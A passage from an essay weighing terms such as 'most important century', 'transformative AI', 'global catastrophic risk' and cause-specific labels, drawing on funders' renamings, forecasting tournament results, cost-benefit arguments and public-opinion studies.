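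His other main argument is that influence has grown over time because knowledge has grown. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and most accepted slavery. They would have done better to leave their money to us than to spend it on what they thought was good. Our successors may be just as far ahead of us. At a real return of 5% a year, money invested for 200 years would grow about 17,000-fold, so a patient donor could leave them far more money.

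MacAskill concedes that humanity still lives on one planet, where a small group can influence everyone, and that growth is extraordinarily fast. If the economy grew at 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Such growth must end, and while it lasts people are more likely than usual to invent the technologies that matter most. He calls this the strongest argument against his view. But he thinks it shows only that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, which is a weak reason to choose this century.

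Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence. Another reply concerns the annual chance of extinction or of permanently locked-in values. MacAskill counts this chance separately, as a reason to discount the future, so it does not affect his measure of influence. If it is high, a donor may have good reason to act now even if people in 2300 would spend the money more wisely, because by then there may be nobody to receive it or nothing left to change.

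MacAskill's argument is stronger as a criticism of the name. Calling this "the most important century" implies that it matters more than every future century, but very little of the practical advice depends on that being true. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety needs to know whether advanced AI is dangerous and whether the work would help. A recruiter could avoid most of the dispute by claiming only that this could be an unusually important century, although that would sound less dramatic.

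### If AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden transition. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal, and expect it to have large economic and social effects over decades. Even if AI systems improve quickly, companies have to turn them into useful products, and workers and institutions have to reorganise around those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. The essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, so they are better evidence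 that user counts can mislead than of how far AI has spread today.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky mainly about the loop from ideas to resources. He thinks automated research could restore explosive growth. They answer that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, and that society will rightly limit how fast anyone can run these. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that self-improving AI would still face these limits. This is a stronger objection to a sudden change in medicine or government than to one in mathematics or software, where a researcher needs little more than a computer. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how much of science and industry AI could speed up before real-world limits slowed it down.

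The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that society should not prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. The last claim matters most for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society more resilient, and in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they discuss ways to do this without restricting what companies can release. Their opponents fear that waiting for clear evidence of danger would mean acting too late.

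"Normal" has also been a troublesome name. The guide has to explain that it does not mean mundane or predictable, and says the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a forum post, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for systems close to human ability within a few decades. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, praises the phrase as a catchphrase but expects people to misinterpret it.

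Sceptics also accept the word "transformative". Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter describes AI as "transformative but normal technology", which in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme is the level of electricity. The term "transformative AI" therefore lets people with opposite expectations work under one heading, but it also obscures what they disagree about. "The most important century" excludes sceptics because it assumes the conclusion they doubt.

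### If the date slips

A label with a date in it can turn out to be false, and forecasts made in 2026 still differ widely. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of an AI successor built without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median chance of 80% that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050.

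Neither forecast is exactly about PASTA. Their dates are more than twenty years apart, but that hardly matters for a label that covers a century. A name tied to 2030 would be much more likely to turn out wrong. The panel's answer still leaves roughly a one in five chance that the century ends without such a system, which would make the century label wrong. "Transformative AI" doesn't specify a date, so a long delay would make the term less urgent but not wrong.

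### Leaving out the danger

On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" as "Navigating Transformative AI". According to its *AI Program Update* (2025), some people had concluded from its grants that it opposed AI, or technological progress in general. It wanted to correct this, and pointed out that it was a major funder of scientific research. It also wanted a name that would cover work on the benefits of AI, which it thought might include some of the most promising opportunities for donors. In a footnote, it gave two lesser reasons: it is better to say what you are for than what you are against, and the new name was shorter.

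Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could have kept the old name by stretching the meaning of "risk". In the announcement, it considers describing work on benefits as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", but concludes that a clearer name would serve readers better. That seems right, because if every missed benefit counts as a risk, readers can no longer tell from the word what a programme is meant to prevent.

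The grants hardly changed. Open Philanthropy said the "vast majority" of the work it funded was still aimed at preventing catastrophe. It gave three reasons for this emphasis: markets neglect such work because everyone shares the benefit, competition encourages companies to spend too little on safety, and governments have been slow to respond. It would keep funding technical safety research, AI governance and the training of new researchers, and its methods for choosing grants stayed the same.

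Open Philanthropy also wrote separately for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. It said its view of how likely humans were to lose control of AI had not changed, and it still found extinction that way "scarily plausible". It still wanted "emergency brake" mechanisms and clear plans at AI laboratories for the most dangerous period. But it gave more weight to other risks and to benefits than someone who thought loss of control was nearly all that mattered, and it believed the new name better reflected that mix.

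The two announcements show a drawback of a neutral name. Open Philanthropy had to tell one audience that it was not against technology and another that it was still afraid of extinction. The old name accurately described most of its spending, while the new one describes the full range of what it might fund. The new name works well for people who read the programme's page, but a newcomer who sees only "Navigating Transformative AI" in a list could reasonably guess that the programme helps businesses adopt chatbots.

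Karnofsky himself worried about a worse misunderstanding. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend accepts the first idea, which is easier to understand, and rushes to make sure the right country or company builds powerful AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases. He was especially worried about national security officials, who are more used to thinking about rival states than about dangers that threaten everyone.

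He tried to prevent this in his own series. He chose a title about a century partly because he expected such a long period to appeal less to the people he worried about than to the people he hoped to attract. He discussed AI with harmful goals before discussing how soon it might arrive, and he accepted invitations to talk about the series but did not seek them out. He did not claim to have got the balance right.

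Putting "risk" back into the name would not solve the problem. Karnofsky has similar doubts about general warnings that AI is dangerous, because a dangerous technology also sounds like a powerful one that a government should get before its rivals do. He would rather people heard that AI could turn on whoever builds it, which gives a government less reason to race. Neither "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" nor "Navigating Transformative AI" conveys that.

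## The case for "global catastrophic risk"

"Global catastrophic risk" puts the danger back in the name without implying that humanity could never recover. It covers a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's population as well as one that kills everybody. People can therefore agree to reduce these risks without first agreeing on how much future generations matter. The label also covers nearly all existential risks, with the possible exception of the comfortable dystopias discussed earlier.

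### How two funders came to use it

Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities and recommends where to give. It has renamed one of its main cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". Michael Townsend, then a researcher there, explained the change in November 2023 in a reply to *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), a forum post that criticised the move away from longtermism.

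Townsend said a cause area should offer the best opportunities to donors with a variety of values. One donor might give to protect future generations. Another might think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely and preventable enough that reducing the risk is the best way to help people alive today. He described the new term as "a kind of superset" that includes existential risk and fits all these motives. He said public relations was not the reason for the change, and that Zabel's memo had helped persuade the organisation. Townsend found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it.

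Giving What We Can's page *Reducing global catastrophic risks* was previously titled "Safeguarding the long-term future". The organisation says there only that the new name better reflects the causes and organisations it now recommends. Much of the page's argument is still longtermist. The organisation appeals to "the entire trajectory of humanity" and warns that donors who give future people less weight might be less interested in the area. The page offers rather little to Townsend's second donor, who is worried about the next few decades. Donations also still go to funds linked to longtermism. According to Giving What We Can's *April news*, its Risks and Resilience Fund splits donations between the Emerging Challenges Fund, formerly the Longtermism Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund.

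Open Philanthropy used to divide its grants into "longtermist" and "near-termist" work. It dropped "near-termism" first, because it thought the word wrongly suggested that this half of its work didn't value future generations. It chose "Global Health and Wellbeing" instead, to describe the outcomes it wanted. It later replaced "longtermism" as well. By 29 September 2023 it was advertising jobs across its "Global Catastrophic Risks" teams, and in the job descriptions it described the group as "formerly known as the Longtermism team".

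The job descriptions give no reason for the second change. Open Philanthropy comes closest to giving one on the page of the team that funds recruitment, formerly "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", where it says that donors who take the scale of a problem seriously will often focus on risks that "could endanger billions of people". Barnes guessed that the motive for changes like these was almost entirely public relations. Zabel replied that this was mostly not her reason, since her memo predated the renaming, and that her shorter AI timelines had since moved her further towards "global catastrophic risk".

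The name was still in use in November 2025, when Rosenfeld and maura (2025) wrote in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* that they expected the team to make well over $500 million in grants that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The 2023 job descriptions list no team for nuclear war, one of the most obvious global catastrophes, so the broad name covers a narrower set of priorities than an outsider would expect.

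### What a government would pay

A democratic government needs a reason for its spending that most voters can accept. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that the best-known longtermist argument cannot provide one. Many people reject its premise, that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The premise could also justify enormous burdens for tiny reductions in risk. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation.

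Shulman and Thornley instead use the method by which American agencies assess road safety. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than most writers use. For the next hundred years they take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a risk of 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is 1.85% per decade. Such an event would kill at least five in nine people alive, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

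They consider a package of measures including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost.

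Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across a thousand worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. By their other figures, preventing a catastrophe in one world in about 1,600 would cover the cost. If the risk is 1.85% a decade, the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even. That share rises to a third if the risk is a tenth as large, which would be hard to achieve with vaccines and treaties. Readers who think Ord's 10% for AI is far too high therefore have good reason to doubt the result.

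The argument for the pandemic measures is more secure because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. Pandemics of this size have come about once a century, so the measures would need to remove about a fifth of the risk. The argument also supports the label "global catastrophic risk" better than "existential risk", because the benefit comes from preventing a disaster from which humanity can recover.

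Longtermists have a fair answer to the charge that their view demands too much. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a state may take from its citizens, just as someone can value foreigners equally without wanting to bankrupt the country to help them. But a finance ministry can't use a limit of this kind to work out how much risk a project must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding, whereas it can use cost-benefit analysis.

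Shulman and Thornley also claim that longtermists would lose little by settling for this method, because it would lead to funding for the best measures against AI and pandemics anyway, and further measures would achieve less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network has already halved the second chance, the same research reduces the total risk by only a quarter of a point. Such diminishing returns are plausible for measures that act on the same chain of events, but a catastrophe with an unrelated cause would need its own remedy.

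### Parfit's three outcomes

The wide label "global catastrophic risk" does not distinguish disasters that leave survivors from those that leave none. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for drawing that distinction. According to the profile *Derek Parfit*, he compared three outcomes at the end of *Reasons and Persons*: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was larger.

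Parfit's view depends on counting everyone who would have lived later. Deaths alone cannot support it, because the last 1% adds little to the toll, as with the pandemics compared earlier. Bostrom has offered 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as a conservative estimate. With that many lives at stake, the deaths in the war hardly affect the comparison, which depends instead on how likely humanity is to reach that future.

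The smaller war also lowers the chance of a long future. Suppose that chance is 80% in a peaceful world and 60% for the war's survivors. The war then lowers it by 20 percentage points, and killing the survivors lowers it by another 60, so Parfit is right. If the survivors have only a 10% chance, the war reduces it by 70 points and killing them reduces it by 10. Parfit's conclusion holds only if the survivors' chance is at least about half that of a peaceful world.

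People who replied to Barnes disagreed about this. One commenter, titotal, asked why humanity would not recover, since survivors could still learn to read. Another, Pablo, answered that a few thousand people would remain vulnerable to other threats for a long time. A third, Arepo, thought effective altruists were far too confident that a collapsed civilisation would eventually spread to the stars. If Arepo is right, even a longtermist should worry nearly as much about a war that kills 99% of people as about extinction, and the term "global catastrophic risk" leaves out less than its critics fear.

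### Do most people see extinction as uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% and one that kills 100%. Those who gave the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

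The researchers gave other participants altered versions of the question. One version described the deaths of zebras, and another described people becoming sterile. A third added a short reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. In the last version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it went extinct. The table gives the percentage of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

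| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Certain utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students and 71 people who put existential risk first. The American result for sterility did not differ significantly from that for the original question.

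Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Their study replaced Parfit's 99% with 80%, which makes recovery more plausible and means that a fifth of humanity dies in the last step, instead of a hundredth. Both changes should favor Parfit's view that the step to extinction is worse, yet fewer than a quarter of the public chose that step.

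Most people, unlike the specialists, therefore already judge disasters roughly as the wide label groups them, by how many people they kill. But the results also suggest that many people who don't draw a line at extinction just haven't thought about what comes afterwards, since a few sentences doubled the share who drew that line. The jump under the utopian version is less useful to a recruiter, who cannot honestly promise a future without sadness.

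### Which danger comes first

The choice of label can change which cause looks most urgent. The best figures on this come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, forecasting various dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, recruited specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. Participants worked in teams and won prizes for persuasive reasoning. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

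Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts. The last column divides the chance of catastrophe by the chance of extinction.

| Danger | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI | AI specialists | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |

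The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

Superforecasters estimated that nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. An official using these estimates would rank nuclear war first under the label "global catastrophic risk" and AI first under "extinction risk". Engineered pathogens rank third under both labels, although their estimated probability falls by the largest proportion when the standard becomes extinction.

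The tournament did not ask about "existential risk", but the ranking would probably be closer to the one for extinction. A nuclear war that people survived could still be an existential catastrophe if it led to an unrecoverable collapse. Ord's estimates allow for that, but they still fall from 5% for a full-scale nuclear war to 0.1% for an existential catastrophe caused by one. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that a longtermist government with a fixed budget would probably move some money from reducing nuclear risk to reducing risks from AI and pandemics. They add that nuclear war is also a risk factor, so its direct contribution of 0.1% understates the case for preventing it.

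The choice of label does not change the order of risks for everyone. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10%, above his 5% for nuclear war, so AI comes first under both labels. With his numbers, the label mainly affects second place. Pandemics are far ahead of nuclear war as an existential danger (3% against 0.1%) but could be behind it as a global catastrophe. The AI specialists' 12% also exceeds the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear war, though comparing two groups of forecasters is risky. The label matters most to people who think AI is fairly unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

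*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of catastrophe from all causes at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found that months of debate produced very little convergence between the two groups, who disagreed most about AI.

The superforecasters' ranking may also be out of date, because they stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chance of catastrophe from AI would need to rise only from 2.13% to just over 4% to overtake nuclear war. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The institute's 2026 panel forecast covers only when that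 technology will arrive, so it does not replace the 2022 comparison between causes. Still, the ratios are probably more durable than the ranking, because they depend largely on how hard it is for a war or a virus to reach every group of survivors, which hasn't changed much since 2022.

Even an agreed ranking of the risks would not settle where to send money. When the institute asked forecasters how to divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, it also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, and the superforecasters gave more to nuclear war than to AI. They seem to have thought that nuclear war was the bigger catastrophic risk but that AI risk was underfunded for its size.

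### Does the wide label blur priorities?

Barnes accepted that the new name would probably attract more donors and workers, but thought it hid too much. From a longtermist point of view, preventing a catastrophe leaves open whether humanity goes on to achieve 1% of its potential or 99%. If preventing extinction moves us from nothing to 1%, there is 99 times as much to gain by improving the future that follows. "Existential risk" at least covers a civilisation permanently stuck at 1%, which "global catastrophic risk" may not cover if nobody dies. Barnes also worried that some futures could contain more suffering than happiness, so that saving humanity would do harm. That objection applies equally to "existential risk", so it gives no reason to prefer that term.

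He also worried that recruiters who believe in longtermism but talk about catastrophes because it sounds better are being dishonest, since they are promoting the work for a reason that is not their own. Vanessa, a commenter who works on technical AI safety, replied that she is not a longtermist and expected many more people like her to join. For them, the wider label matches their real reason for doing the work. Arepo thought the older pitch was the misleading one. Alexander and Nanda had told listeners that they might die, but a recruiter who cares only about disasters with almost no survivors would ignore most of the events that could kill those listeners.

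Barnes's hardest question was what people like Vanessa should do with their money. He doubted that reducing these risks helps people and animals alive today more than other charities do. Shulman and Thornley's numbers allow a rough check. If a $400 billion package lowers the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives in expectation worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, each life costs $16,000. Both figures are far below the $7 million at which a government might value a life, but above the several thousand dollars for which a donor could save someone from malaria. The best measures in the package would be much cheaper per life than the average. Still, the wide label suits governments better than it suits donors who compare every cause and count only present lives.

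Zabel argues that even if the label blurs priorities, people can learn the finer distinctions after it has drawn them in. Schubert's experiment partly supports her, since the reminder raised the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%. But half still disagreed, and the experiment measured opinions only minutes after the reminder.

Changing people's priorities looks harder. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked some Americans to think about a threat to a city of a million people before considering all of humanity. This lowered their median threshold for making extinction prevention society's top priority from a 20% chance of extinction to 9.5%, but did not change their preferences between preventing extinction and spending on things like healthcare and education.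 In another study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh a small probability against a huge loss also did not change priorities. Recruits who choose to spend months in the field may be more open to persuasion than paid survey participants, but they may not all come to share the recruiter's priorities.

A donor who gives to prevent pandemics can leave the choice of vaccines and detection systems to a fund manager, whether the donor's concern is for people now living or for future generations. But a donor who gave for the sake of people now living would have reason to feel misled if the money went to a project that only longtermists would want, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation. This could happen under Giving What We Can's new label, since Townsend said the organisation would be happy to recommend projects that make sense only to longtermists. It could avoid the problem by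 stating beside each such project that the case for it depends on future generations.

Shulman and Thornley propose something similar for governments. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens are willing to pay to honour their moral commitments, and longtermists can try to persuade people that caring about the distant future is one of those commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for it, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and tell voters exactly what the money was for.

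## The case for naming each cause

Naming the danger is the simplest way to tell people what their money is for. A health minister who asks for a "pandemic preparedness" budget does not have to define a catastrophe, defend a view about future generations or explain what viruses have to do with AI. The critic in Zabel's memo wanted recruiters to take a similar approach and bring people straight into work on AI or biological risk.

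### One danger at a time

Each danger requires different experts and remedies. A virologist can judge how quickly a vaccine could follow an outbreak, but has no special insight into whether an officer at a radar station might mistake a research rocket for a missile. Governments reduce nuclear risk through treaties, inspections and safer launch procedures, and biological risk through vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. AI developers test their models before release and study how to make them behave as intended. Most governments divide responsibility along similar lines, so health ministries don't handle nuclear arms negotiations. An official who receives a report on "existential risk" has to find the chapter that concerns their department, while a report on biosecurity can be sent directly to the officials responsible for it.

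Separate labels also let people disagree about one danger while they work on another. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. A superforecaster who finds the specialists' estimates of AI risk implausible can join a campaign for arms control without first having to debate superintelligence.

Logically, a broad label should be easier to accept than a narrow one, because it requires only that at least one of the dangers it covers be serious. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that nuclear war is a serious danger, 80% sure about engineered pandemics and 30% sure about AI. If these judgements are independent, the listener should be almost 99% sure that at least one of the three is serious. But the listener may think the speaker is claiming that all three are serious, and should be only about 22% sure of that. The case for separate labels therefore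 depends on how people interpret a list of dangers, and especially on whether the least plausible one makes the others less credible.

Isaac King (2024) describes one way this could happen in the LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of doom, usually from AI. King thinks the term helps to turn people who worry about AI into a single tribe of "doomers", whom opponents can dismiss as soon as one of them makes a bad argument. He is writing only about AI, but a label that covers several dangers gives critics more claims to choose from. If a forecast that advanced AI will arrive by 2030 turns out wrong, it won't hurt the reputation of a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, unless the group has joined the AI forecasters under one name.

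King also points out that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centring their public argument on explicit probabilities. Each campaign also named a single danger, though King draws no conclusion from this. Photographs of Hiroshima probably helped the nuclear campaign more than its name did.

King calls his post "complete speculation". One commenter doubted that the term mattered much, and thought the belief that AI might kill everyone was far easier to ridicule than any word for it. King replied that people pay more attention to short phrases than to the ideas behind them. One participant in the thread rejected the label "effective altruist" because of the movement's association with atheism, but strongly favoured slowing down AI. This is only one person, but cause-specific labels are supposed to reach people with such views.

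Another commenter called "existential risk" a "very gnarly concept" and thought its technical meaning would confuse more people than it helped. The commenter preferred to name the specific outcome the speaker has in mind, such as extinction or an AI takeover. MacAskill made a related complaint in a forum comment, correcting a writer who had treated a 20% existential risk as an 80% chance of survival. People can survive an existential catastrophe, so the writer would have avoided this mistake by estimating the chance of extinction instead.

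This advice only partly supports cause-specific labels. "AI takeover" names both a cause and an outcome, but "human extinction" names only an outcome, which many causes could produce. The commenter was recommending concrete language, and "AI safety" and "biosecurity" are fairly vague, because a listener cannot tell from either label what might go wrong.

### How a large funder divides its money

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it turned its programmes from internal divisions into funds. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), outside donors can now join a fund to support a specific cause, and each fund has its own page and featured grants. Most of the funds are named after one cause or field, such as Global Aid Policy and Abundance & Growth, which are both mentioned in the press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The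 main funds for catastrophic risks are Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness.

Coefficient Giving made the change to attract more donors. Most of the money it had given away came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In an essay on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) offers its fund against lead poisoning as a model. Philanthropists had been spending only $10–15 million a year on the problem. A donor who had been looking into environmental toxins settled on lead and suggested a pooled fund, and twelve partners eventually committed more than $125 million.

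Donors are easier to persuade about lead than about preventing catastrophes, though, because researchers can measure lead in people's blood. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Nobody can measure a fall in the probability of bioterrorism in this way, and Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less useful for such grants. The lead fund is good evidence that donors will pool money for a named cause, but weaker evidence that they would do so for biosecurity.

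Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund supports work that "falls outside our dedicated AI and biosecurity funds", and has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. It funds academic research, people who want to change career, and networks, including effective altruism, that direct talent and money towards these risks. Its stated priorities do not include arms control. Someone who wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war would find no dedicated fund and no obvious place in this one, even though nuclear war has an established group of experts and is probably the danger that the public knows best.

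Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme, which funded recruitment and training, was harder to divide because some of its work concerned AI and some cut across several risks. The organisation split the work between the AI fund and the leftover fund but kept the team and its structure the same. The division also appears in the calls for proposals. According to *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism*, a notice that the Depression Center reposted, two calls, one for transformative AI and one for a wide range of other topics, replaced a single 2021 call for outreach projects. People whose projects would have qualified in 2021 but fit neither new call can use a general application.

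Separate funds also give donors more say in how money is divided between causes. If most donors prefer one fund, the split may differ from the one Coefficient Giving would have chosen. The organisation accepts this in order to bring in more money.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, narrowed its work in 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people with the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had kept producing advice about many others.

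80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the organisation's reasons. Its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They saw an opportunity to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed, and believed they could help more people take that opportunity. They also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well while continuing with everything else.

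The organisation kept its old articles and podcasts available, and its job board still lists work outside AI, though with a higher bar for inclusion. It planned to do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI and less to build up effective altruism. Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI to go well, rather than how closely it was related to AI, so they could still cover how AI makes biological risks worse. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, were a harder case. 80,000 Hours gives its updates on them as an example of work that might be worth doing even if it isn't directly related to AI.

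The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, although it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Its focus on AI did not change, but an organisation named after the date would have found the revision harder to explain.

80,000 Hours could choose to focus on AI only because it had compared several causes. It still calls itself "cause-impartial", meaning that it wants to work in whatever field lets it do the most good, and it describes the new strategy as a bet that might not pay off. Someone who had only heard about AI could not have judged whether the bet was sensible. The organisation also admits that its shift to AI leaves other causes more neglected. It suggests that somebody could start a careers service for biosecurity or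 nuclear security, which is a good idea, but those fields would go without one until somebody does.

### What falls between the labels

Some dangers have no experts or responsible agency yet, and under a system of separate labels nobody has the job of finding them. AI was once close to this position. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and claims to have "jumpstarted" the field. A funder that gave only to established causes would have missed that chance. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how much additional money could achieve, and how little other donors give. The last criterion favours dangers that have few backers, but somebody has to notice a danger before applying it.

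A defender of separate labels can answer that this search is a job for a few researchers and grant-makers, and that the public doesn't need to hear about it. A funder could look for neglected dangers under a broad heading and then present each one under its own name. This seems right for private funders, but it works less well for a government, which may have to persuade voters to pay for the search before anyone knows what it will find.

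Work that helps with several dangers can be neglected when each cause is named separately. Specialists in nuclear war and in volcanic eruptions, for example, might each reasonably leave food reserves to the other. Coefficient Giving's leftover fund is one solution, but a fairly burdensome one, because it requires keeping a broad category in the accounts even if most donors and applicants never use the name.

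Without a common term, comparing causes is the hardest task, and it isn't easy even with one. A commenter asked King whether dangers other than AI belonged in p(doom). King conceded that he had left them out, and that one person might give a high figure because of bioterrorism while another took the figure to be about AI. The commenter then made up a model with a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom, a 15% chance that AI directly prevents one, and a 50% chance that humans cause doom with or without AI, and asked what single number this came to. Another participant sensibly replied that nobody should reduce it to one. But sorting the numbers by cause would also be hard, because the 15% belongs partly to AI and partly to whatever disaster AI prevents.

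### The same question inside each cause

Cause-specific labels are also broader than they look. In Australia and New Zealand, "biosecurity" usually means keeping foreign pests and diseases away from farms and wildlife.

People worried about the worst pandemics responded with a narrower label. In 2017, a group at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks". The term covers diseases that emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or come from a deliberate attack, if they could cause a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector could not control even together.

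The term separates such disasters from the everyday work of public health. Seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but health services expect and can manage it, so it falls outside the definition. So does a small anthrax attack, even though it is deliberate. Antibiotic resistance probably does too, because it spreads slowly. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so some cases are unclear, including COVID-19. The pandemic was sudden and worldwide, and governments failed to contain it, but they kept functioning and had vaccines within a year.

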